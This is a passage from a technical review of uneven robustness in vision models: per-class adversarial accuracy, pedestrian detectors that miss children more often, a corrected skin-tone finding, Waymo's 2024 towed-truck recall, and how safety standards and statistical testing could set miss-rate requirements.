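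| Method | Compared by | Average accuracy under attack | Worst class under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Li and Liu | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| Benz and colleagues' reweighting | Li and Liu | 40.3% | 29.2% |
| FRL, weights and limits | Li and Liu | 45.9% | 26.1% |
| WAT | Li and Liu | 46.0% | 30.1% |
| TRADES | Jin and colleagues | 49.1% | 20.7% |
| CFA | Jin and colleagues | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| Confusion-matrix penalty | Jin and colleagues | 49.9% | 33.8% |

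The earlier methods lowered average accuracy by 2.6 to 8.3 points, while the last two did not lower it relative to this baseline. On a larger network with stronger initial training, Jin and colleagues' method raised accuracy on the worst class from 25.8% to 37.0% and lowered the average from 56.2% to 54.7%, whereas FRL raised the worst class by only 2 points and lowered the average by almost 10.

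More data and larger networks help every class but leave a gap. A very large network trained with a million generated images reached 63.3% average accuracy under attack, but 35.1% on its worst class. Jin and colleagues' method lowered the average to 62.7% and raised the worst class to 39.3%. On TinyImageNet, it raised the worst class from zero to 4%, or two images out of 50.

Training may also be able to target single images instead of whole classes. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that regularising hard examples made both the five easier and the five harder CIFAR-10 classes more robust.

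### GF-Score and the measures of disparity

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) evaluated 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, many of them from 2019 to 2021. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Cars were the strongest class in ten. The models were trained with many different methods, which supports Benz and colleagues' view that the gap between classes comes from the images.

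The method doesn't attack the models. It gives each image the score

g = √(π/2) × max(p_correct − p_runner-up, 0),

where the two p's are the model's confidence in the correct class and in the strongest wrong one. Under the method's assumptions, no change of the pixel values smaller than g can alter the answer. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squared differences. Averaging g over a class's images gives the class score, from which Shah and colleagues calculate four measures:

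- The Robustness Disparity Index (RDI) is the highest class score minus the lowest.
- The Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient (NRGC) is half the average difference between two classes, divided by the mean score. It is zero if all classes are equal.
- Worst-Case Class Robustness (WCR) is the lowest class score.
- The Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score (FP-GREAT) is the mean score minus half the RDI.

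| Model | Accuracy under attack | Mean score | RDI | NRGC | WCR | FP-GREAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 82.3% | 0.465 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.283 | 0.298 |
| Wu2020 | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| Engstrom2019 | 69.2% | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to be less even, because the RDI rises with the mean score. Wu2020 has the lowest RDI of the 17 models, but its scores are low for every class, which leaves little room for a large difference. Relative to the mean, its classes are less equal than those of Rebuffi_extra, and its weakest class has a sixth of the protection of Rebuffi_extra's weakest class. Across all the models, the NRGC mostly falls as robustness rises, which contradicts the conclusion from the RDI. As with the errors on cats and cars, the conclusion depends on whether one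 measures the gap by subtraction or division.

The scores also depend on a model's confidence. Wu2020 withstands attacks better than Engstrom2019 but has a lower mean score. Comparing classes within one model is therefore safer than comparing models. Two of the five ImageNet models in the study had at least one class with a score of 0.000, even though their mean scores were 0.28 and 0.36.

### Which classes are hard under rotation and viewpoint change

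All the results on adversarial training so far concern pixel noise, and different classes can be hard when the image changes in another way. The order of difficulty varies even among changes to pixel values. Benz and colleagues found that cats were the weakest class under attack, but dogs were the weakest under most natural corruptions, such as frost.

The best class-level evidence on rotation dates from 2017, when *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* turned ImageNet photographs by 90 degrees and measured the loss of accuracy for groups of classes. The loss was 55% for vehicles, 50% for buildings, 45% for hoofed mammals, 39% for aquatic birds and only 4% for invertebrates. Vehicles lost the most, even though they are among the easiest classes under pixel noise. This is probably because training photographs nearly always show vehicles upright but show insects and other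 invertebrates at many angles. The loss was also small for round objects and those with a distinctive texture, such as zebras.

Shape matters in the same way when the object itself turns. *3DB* (2021) found that accuracy on rendered objects varied little with orientation for tennis balls and baseballs but widely for drills. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested large pretrained models that label the parts of an image. Guitar stands scored well below the baseline for every model at every change of viewpoint, probably because they are so thin.

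Adversarial training on viewpoints, unlike training against pixel noise, didn't lower accuracy on any class in the one small comparison available. On the real videos of mugs, chairs, cameras, shoes and computers, Ruan and colleagues' method raised ResNet-50's accuracy for all five kinds of object, but chairs stayed about 59 points behind mugs.

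## Pedestrian detectors and the children they miss

Per-class accuracy only shows unevenness between classes labeled in a dataset. Pedestrian detectors usually have a single class for everyone on foot, so the overall miss rate can be low even when the miss rate for children is high. Measuring the difference requires extra labels that distinguish children from adults.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, added such labels to 8,311 street images from four driving datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and the American dataset BDD100K. Two people independently judged from appearance whether each pedestrian was a child or an adult and male or female, and a third helped settle disagreements. BDD100K already had skin-tone labels for some people. In total, there were 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone. Only 591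 of the pedestrians were children.

Li and colleagues excluded people under 50 pixels tall and people largely hidden by other objects. They ran eight ready-made detectors and counted a person as found if a detector's box overlapped the labelled box by more than 50%. The first four detectors in the table recognise many kinds of object, and the other four are specialised for pedestrians.

| Miss rate | Adults | Children | Male | Female | Light skin | Dark skin |
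|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 9.8% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 30.9% | 32.9% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 33.5% | 35.3% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 29.8% | 31.0% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
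| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.3% | 21.5% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by 20.14 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

The size of the gap between children and adults is a poor guide to which detector is safest for children. CSP has the smallest gap, 12.7 points, but it misses half of the children. Faster R-CNN has a gap of 20.8 points and misses about a quarter of them. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), the most accurate detector similarly found more of the children than the runner-up did, despite having a very large gap.

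The average gap between male and female pedestrians was 1.19 points, which wasn't significant. This comparison leaves out about 4,000 people whose gender the annotators didn't label. The published averages imply that the detectors missed roughly 38% of these people, a much higher share than for those with gender labels, so the gender result covers the pedestrians who were easier to detect.

### The skin-tone gap and its correction

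The first version of Li and colleagues' paper, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (August 2023), reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.52 points. News reports repeated the figure, as did a King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). In later versions of the paper, the detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 0.44 points. The press release still had no correction in September 2025.

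The results for dry weather show where the change came from, because they exist in both an earlier and a later form:

| Miss rate in dry weather | Light skin, earlier | Dark skin, earlier | Light skin, later | Dark skin, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |
| Average of all eight | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

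YOLOX and RetinaNet account for nearly all of the correction. In the earlier results, they missed a third of dark-skinned people, while Faster R-CNN missed only 3%. Li and colleagues had concluded that one-stage detectors, which find and classify objects in a single step, discriminate most against dark-skinned pedestrians. The later figures for YOLOX and RetinaNet contradict this.

The methods don't explain the change, since both versions use eight detectors with the same names, four datasets and the same definition of a miss. All four general detectors also missed fewer adults in the later results (10.5% instead of 28.3% for YOLOX), while results for the four specialised ones hardly changed. This suggests that Li and colleagues reran the general detectors with different models or settings. A better model would lower miss rates, but wouldn't by itself explain why the old YOLOX results were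 so bad for one group and so good for the other. An error in processing the output of two detectors would fit the pattern, though Li and colleagues don't report one. The introduction to the later version still includes the claim that the detectors show significant bias by skin tone.

The new average also combines two opposite results. The four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 2.5 points on average, and the difference was significant for three of them. The four specialised detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.6 points on average, but they missed more than half of the people in each group.

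The correction barely changed the age gap. In dry weather, the gap was 21.95 points in the earlier results and 21.28 in the later ones.

### An earlier study that found lower scores for darker skin

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern had already reported a skin-tone gap on BDD100K in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors developed to predict how easily skin burns, and compared types 1 to 3 with types 4 to 6. They labelled only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators disagreed too often about smaller ones. Li and colleagues seem to have used the skin-tone labels that Wilson and colleagues made for the training images, since the counts match exactly (2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people).

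For eight detectors, average precision was 92.0 for lighter skin and 91.4 for darker skin when a box had to overlap the person by 50%. At 75% overlap, the scores were 67.1 and 55.9. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. Li and colleagues' corrected result agrees with the comparison at 50%, but they didn't test at 75%.

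Wilson and colleagues then tested three possible causes. They removed people who were partly hidden, separated day from night, and gave darker-skinned people more weight in training. Lighter-skinned people were about 3.5 times as common in the training data. The table gives average precision at 75% overlap. The last four rows are for a single Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K.

| Test | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
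|---|---|---|
| Eight detectors, everyone | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Eight detectors, partly hidden people removed | 74.6 | 62.1 |
| One detector, everyone | 59.8 | 53.5 |
| One detector, daytime | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| One detector, night | 41.7 | 53.2 |
| One detector, triple weight on darker skin | 63.4 | 58.3 |

Occlusion doesn't explain the gap, which was slightly wider when partly hidden people were excluded. Low light doesn't explain it either, because the gap remained in daylight and reversed at night, although the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people. Tripling the weight on darker-skinned people in training raised both groups' scores but narrowed the gap only from 6.3 points to 5.1. That test changed how much training emphasised the smaller group, so it can't show what more varied pictures of darker-skinned people would have done. In the experiments on rare classes, repeating or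 reweighting a few images was a poor substitute for variety.

The gap is uncertain because the test set had only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the scores could be off by up to 8 points for the lighter-skinned group and 17 for the darker-skinned group, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The gap still appeared in every detector they tried and in the larger training set.

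More recent results are mixed. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on FACET, a set of photographs with skin-tone labels. DETR did best on people with the lightest skin and worst on those with the darkest. When they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, it detected darker-skinned people more reliably, so the composition of the scene can reverse the result. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that the performance of YOLO11, a newer detector, differed only slightly by gender and skin tone, and was slightly better for darker skin.

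### Darkness, contrast and rain

Li and colleagues compared day and night images using the average of their eight detectors:

| Miss rate | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Darkness raised the miss rate for every group by at least 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that it also widens the gap between children and adults, which was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night. This is weak evidence, because the night images include only about 70 children, so the night miss rate for children could be off by as much as 11 points either way. In relative terms the gap narrowed, since children were missed 2.2 times as often as adults by day and 1.7 times as often at night.

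The evidence on gender is stronger. By day there was practically no difference, but at night all eight detectors missed female pedestrians more often than male ones, six of them significantly so. The skin-tone gap at night was 3.2 points, with light-skinned people missed more often. King's College London had instead announced a bias against dark-skinned people that grew in dim light.

The gender gap widened as contrast fell, much as it did in darkness. The age gap stayed large at every contrast level and grew at low contrast for the general detectors. At low contrast, CSP and PRNet missed dark-skinned people more often, while RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN missed light-skinned people more often. Rain left the average age gap almost the same (21.3 points without rain and 21.6 with it), but every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a sample of only 20 children.

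Li and colleagues propose brightening images and raising the contrast before detection, but their comparisons don't test whether this helps. Night photographs differ from daytime ones in more than brightness, for example in headlight glare and sensor noise.

### Why children might be harder to detect

Size is the most obvious cause. Li and colleagues found that children had smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that the people detectors missed had smaller boxes than the people they found. The 50-pixel limit reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. When a 1.75-metre adult is 100 pixels tall in the image, a one-metre child at the same distance is only 57 pixels tall.

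Another possible reason is posture. Brandão suggested that children are harder to detect partly because they run, bend down and sit more than adults. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, provide some evidence against the claim about running. They measured how posture affected eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. Their program worked out each person's posture from labelled joints such as knees and elbows. The overall miss rate was 22.5%, and the table gives the average effect of posture on it.

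| Comparison | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Straight legs close together, rather than bent or apart | +6.8 points |
| Straight elbows, rather than at least one bent | +4.9 points |
| Side view, rather than front view | +3.0 points |
| Side view, rather than back view | +6.3 points |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden, rather than visible | +21.1 points |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, rather than visible | +12.2 points |
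| An eye, an ear or the nose hidden, rather than visible | +4.7 points |

The detectors found people with bent or spread legs more easily than people standing still. The experiment had no age labels, but if this holds for children too, running should make them easier to detect. It also had no separate category for crouching or sitting, so those postures could still be a problem. The side view matters for everyone because drivers see people crossing the road from the side. Further training on pedestrian images reduced YOLOv12-S's gaps for legs and elbows but widened its gap between side and back views from 3.7 to 7.9 points.

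Occlusion probably explains little of the 20-point gap, because Li and colleagues excluded heavily hidden people. It could widen the gap on a real street, where a parked car's bonnet that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a small child. The figures for single joints don't isolate each joint's effect, since a person with a hidden ankle often has a hidden knee as well.

Having too few children in the training images could also contribute. Brandão points out that children under 15 were only 18% of the French population and many are in school when researchers take street photographs. Children were 7% of the 589 people in Brandão's test images. On average, the 33 detectors, mostly of older types, missed children 1.3 times as often as adults. The ratio was 1.24 for detectors trained only on the INRIA dataset and 1.71 for those trained on a combination that included the Caltech dataset. The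 choice of training images may therefore matter, but the detectors also differed in design, and the study tested them all on the same 40 or so children.

None of these studies tested this cause directly by varying only the share of children in the training images. Reweighting, which Wilson and colleagues tried for skin tone, would require age labels on the training images. Brandão notes that privacy concerns, and in some countries legal limits on photographing children, make such data hard to collect.

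### A comparison at matched size

To separate size from the other causes, researchers could sort pedestrians into groups of similar pixel height and occlusion, then compare children and adults within each group. The matched gap is

G = Σ w_b (C_b − A_b), summed over all groups b,

where C_b and A_b are the miss rates of children and adults in group b, and w_b is the share of the children who are in that group. In this invented example, 70% of the children but only 30% of the adults are under 100 pixels tall:

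| Height in the image | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100 pixels | 40% | 45% |
| Over 100 pixels | 10% | 12% |
| All | 19% | 35% |

The overall gap is 16 points, but the gap at matched sizes is about 4 (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2). Size would then be responsible for about 12 of the 16 points, and posture, body shape and training data would have to account for the rest.

No published study seems to have made this comparison for real children on real streets. Pathiraja and colleagues came closest, using the driving simulator CARLA to control the weather and the type of pedestrian. DETR detected child-sized pedestrians less well than adults, while gender and skin tone made little difference. When they sorted the detections into three distance groups by the area of the bounding box, the difference between children and adults disappeared in the nearest group.

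This supports size as a major cause, with some reservations. The distance comparison left out the people DETR missed, because it measured only the model's confidence in those it found. The groups were also broad, so children could still be smaller than adults in the same group, and the simulator offered only a few types of pedestrian. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their measurements on real pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, and the average effects of posture and viewing angle changed by less than 1.5 points. Their work shows that such a check is practical when a dataset is large enough.

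Children could still be less safe than adults even if detectors missed both equally often at the same image size, because a car approaches both from the same distances and a child looks smaller at any given distance. The miss rate at equal distance therefore matters more for safety. The comparison at equal image size shows whether developers should work on small objects in general or on children in particular.

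### Wheelchair users

Li and colleagues name disability as an attribute that researchers still need to label. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images with separate classes for people using wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but the images show only indoor settings such as hospitals. *PMMA* (2026) introduces more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrians, including users of wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and compares seven detectors on them.

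Separate categories matter because wheelchair users differ from most pedestrians in ways that affect detection. They are seated, so they appear shorter in the image, and the chair covers part of their legs. Khoshkdahan and colleagues didn't study wheelchair users, but their results suggest that hidden legs would raise the miss rate.

### From single images to a moving car

These miss rates come from tests of publicly available detectors on single images, so they don't measure how often a car on the road would miss a pedestrian. Brandão notes that a driving system sees the same person in many successive frames and may combine cameras with lidar or radar.

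Faster R-CNN missed a child in 26% of frames, but single-image tests can't show how often it would miss the same child in five frames in a row. If each miss were independent, the rate would be only about 0.1%. The misses aren't independent, because successive frames show the child in nearly the same posture and light, so the true rate is somewhere between 0.1% and 26%. Other sensors could reduce it further, but Brandão warns that lidar data may also contain too few children.

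Jie Zhang, who worked on Li and colleagues' study, said in the King's College London release that manufacturers don't publish the details of their detection software. But Zhang was "quite sure" that they face the same biases, because they usually build on the same open-source systems. Zhang's reasoning supports testing commercial systems for an age gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be. Manufacturers can train on their own images and add other sensors. Even among the eight open detectors, the miss rate for children ranged from 26% to 61%.

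## Safety requirements for driving perception and the 2024 Waymo recall

Manufacturers don't publish the details of their detection software, but in the United States they have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports are among the few public records of how driverless cars fail in traffic. In February 2024, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, filed a report about two collisions with the same truck.

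### Two collisions with one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was towing a pickup truck backwards through Phoenix, Arizona. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane, while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

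A pickup towed backwards rolls on its front wheels, which can steer. In this case, they had turned far enough to keep the pickup at an angle to the tow truck. Waymo says this "persistent orientation mismatch" caused its software to predict the pickup's path incorrectly.

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception finds objects and estimates their position and direction, prediction estimates where they will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses the car's path. Waymo attributes this failure to prediction. Its accounts give no evidence that the pickup went undetected or that a network misclassified it, as classifiers did with school buses in unusual poses.

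Waymo hasn't published the path its software predicted, and its filing lists the cause as "not reported". Such an error could arise if a program assumes that vehicles travel in the direction they point. If the pickup pointed 20 degrees away from the direction of the lane and moved at 10 metres per second, the program would predict that it would move 3.4 metres sideways within a second (10 × sin 20°), which could take it out of the lane. In reality, the pickup would not move sideways and would still block part of the lane.

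Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, before it filed the recall. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a situation that one car mishandles will probably cause the same error in the next, as happened in the second collision.

### Later recalls

Waymo has filed at least five more recalls since then. The entries below for poles and barriers come from two summaries of NHTSA's records, *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024) and *Software may cause vehicle to hit roadway barrier* (2025). The entries for school buses, floods and construction zones come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

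| Reported | What the car could do | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Fail to avoid a pole or similar object | Driving software and maps |
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Driving software, stage unclear |
| December 2025 | Drive on before a school bus had turned off its flashing lights | Decision |
| May 2026 | Slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane | Decision |
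| June 2026 | Enter motorway construction zones at speed | Decision, recognition or both |

The June 2026 recall, which covered 3,871 cars, comes closest to a failure of perception. In six incidents in Phoenix that April, Waymo cars didn't recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes this to software that prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

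None of these recalls is known to involve an object's orientation, as the towed-truck failure did. As in that case, though, one weakness caused several construction-zone failures in quick succession, including five in Phoenix on a single day.

### From "detect pedestrians reliably" to numbers

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the car stops for pedestrians", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Developers define the component's role in the vehicle and write its safety requirements. They then collect evidence on the data, the training, the finished model and the component's behaviour after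 installation.

The guidance uses the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, which Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) had worked out in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*. The requirements become more specific at each step:

1. The car must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.
2. The operating conditions are British roads in daylight, in variable weather. Outside them, the car hands over to a driver or switches to a fail-safe mode.
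3. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it.
4. In a video with 30 frames per second, the detector may miss a person in at most one frame out of five, and it must place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.
5. The detector must identify people whatever their pose relative to the camera.

The 50 metres come from the car's assumed top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking, which reduces the speed by 20 km/h every second. Braking at this rate takes three seconds and 25 metres, although Gauerhof and colleagues describe all 50 metres as stopping distance. The other 25 metres in effect give the system 1.5 seconds to react. The detector is allowed to miss single frames because the next part of the software ignores changes that last only one frame.

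Gauerhof and colleagues then checked a detector and its public training data against such requirements. The table gives the detector's log-average miss rate, which is the miss rate averaged over several false-alarm rates.

| Height in the image | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | Over 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 pixels | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
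| 200–400 pixels | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |

The overall figure of 29% is of little use for the crossing because the miss rate depends so strongly on size. Most pedestrians in the data were also very close to the car, so the data couldn't show how well the detector works at 50 metres. The data also lacked people with disabilities, running pedestrians, fog and some British types of crossing. Writing the requirements down first revealed these gaps before anyone relied on the detector.

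A detector can meet a safety requirement while failing on a critical class. The York guidance requires the detector to identify "any person" in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If evaluators measured accuracy as the share of people found, and 7% of those people were children, as in Brandão's test images, a detector that found every adult and missed every child would score exactly 0.93 and pass. The requirement on pose has a different weakness, because it gives no number. A testable requirement would be that, on British roads in daylight, the detector misses fewer than 1% of children who are 25 to 50 metres away and have their backs to the car.

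The permitted miss rate should follow from the risk to people on the road. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives an example for stop signs. It starts with the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many signs the car will pass, how many frames show each one and how much distance the car needs to brake. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.

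The example also requires the detector to report a nonexistent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames per second, a 1% error rate would still mean a false stop sign about every three seconds. The requirement is therefore safe only if later software combines several frames or checks the sign against other information, such as the car's location.

Hawkins also requires training data for every realistic combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels of these six features make 1,728 combinations. The dataset in the example has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or about 1,200 per class, so each class has less than one image per combination. Hawkins fills some of the gaps with synthetic images. The list doesn't include the camera's angle to the sign.

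### How many tests a miss rate requires

Suppose the true miss rate is p. The chance that a detector finds the person in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more to pass such a test at most 5% of the time, n has to satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

It takes 299 trials without a single miss to support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

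This covers one kind of person, seen from one range of angles at one range of distances. Testing four classes (adults, children, cyclists and wheelchair users) across six 60-degree angle bands and three distance bands gives 72 combinations, which require 21,528 trials in total.

The 95% confidence holds for each cell separately, not for all 72 together. If the true miss rate were 1% in every cell, about 5% of the cells, or three or four, would pass by luck. A developer who then limited the car to the conditions that had passed would be relying on those lucky results. Keeping the chance of even one cell passing by luck below 5% takes 724 trials per cell, or 52,128 in total.

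The developer could instead reject the detector if it missed anyone in any cell. A detector with a bad cell would then pass at most 5% of the time, even with 299 trials per cell. But this rule would also reject very good detectors. One that missed only one person in 1,000 would be expected to make about 22 misses in 21,528 trials. Allowing a few misses per cell makes the test fairer to good detectors, but takes more trials for the same confidence:

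| Misses allowed per cell | Trials per cell | Trials for 72 cells | Chance that a detector with a 0.1% miss rate passes a given cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 21,528 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 34,056 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 45,216 | 97% |

The trials also have to be independent, and successive video frames of the same person aren't. If a test has n frames, with m frames of each person, and the results for two frames of the same person have a correlation of ρ, the frames are worth roughly

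n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 300 frames of ten children and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 19 trials. Each trial should therefore be a separate encounter, with a rule for how many missed frames make it a failure.

Sampling angles within a 60-degree band can also miss a single angle where an object detector fails, and the certification methods described earlier can't yet rule out such failures for these detectors.

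A grid of cells does not cover situations that nobody thought to include, such as a pickup truck being towed backwards at an angle. Driving can reveal such situations, but slowly. By February 2024, Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver. If a situation occurs once in 10 million miles on average, a fleet must drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

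### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act

Standards and laws require manufacturers to set and justify such numbers but mostly don't specify them. The main standard for the safety of car electronics, ISO 26262 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers faults such as a broken chip or a programming error. But a detector can miss a child even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of hazard.

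Manufacturers who follow ISO 21448 identify hazards and the conditions that trigger them, and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. One of the standard's examples of an acceptable risk is one accident per X kilometres, where the manufacturer has to determine X. Manufacturers also test the car in known scenarios, evaluate the risk from unknown ones and keep monitoring it after release. ISO (2022) lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of hazards, and notes that this is particularly relevant to machine learning. In the standard's terms, the position of the towed pickup would be a triggering condition, and the software's inability to predict its motion would be a functional insufficiency.

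ISO 21448 covers systems ranging from driver assistance to full automation in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. ISO published it in June 2022 and marked it for revision on 14 October 2025. It remains current while ISO works on a successor.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk, so manufacturers have to build a safety argument for each project.

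The document does set rules for that argument. According to Hawkins, developers must link each AI safety requirement to a safety requirement for the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. Every test needs a pass criterion. If the AI meets its requirements for only some inputs, its developers must tell the team responsible for the larger system. A team whose detector missed too many cyclists seen from behind would therefore have to report this, even if the detector's average performance was good. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects for successors.

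*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The systems should withstand errors and faults, and include protection against inputs that an attacker has altered.

The article doesn't give a figure for "appropriate", but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions. A provider could declare a high average accuracy even if its system performs badly on one class, unless the benchmarks or later guidance require separate figures for each class.

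Article 15 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. But under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, it doesn't apply directly to vehicles, such as cars, that need EU type approval, the official check that a model meets the rules for sale. The Commission only has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new type-approval rules on AI safety components.

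### What simulation adds

A simulator can supply the test cases that are hardest to collect on roads. It can show a wheelchair user from behind at 50 metres in 299 street scenes, and no one is in danger if the car fails to brake. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses the York method to build a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs entirely in a simulator.

However, 299 successes in a simulator support a miss rate below 1% only in that simulator. Rendered people may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, and improvements may barely carry over to real photographs, as happened when Ruan and colleagues trained on rendered viewpoints. Developers therefore need to repeat some of the simulated scenes on a test track and compare the miss rates. Hawkins and colleagues note that the simulator itself may need its own approval process.

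A simulator also contains only what its programmers have put in. They can now easily add a pickup being towed backwards at an angle, but before December 2023 someone would have had to think of it. Randomly varying the angle between a tow truck and its load might have produced the case, if the simulator had allowed the towed vehicle's front wheels to steer.

### What sensor fusion adds

Sensor fusion combines camera data with data from lidar, radar or other sources. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with several parallel channels that all feed one database of objects. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the lidar may still detect them.

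How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail together. If two sensors each miss a share p of pedestrians and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

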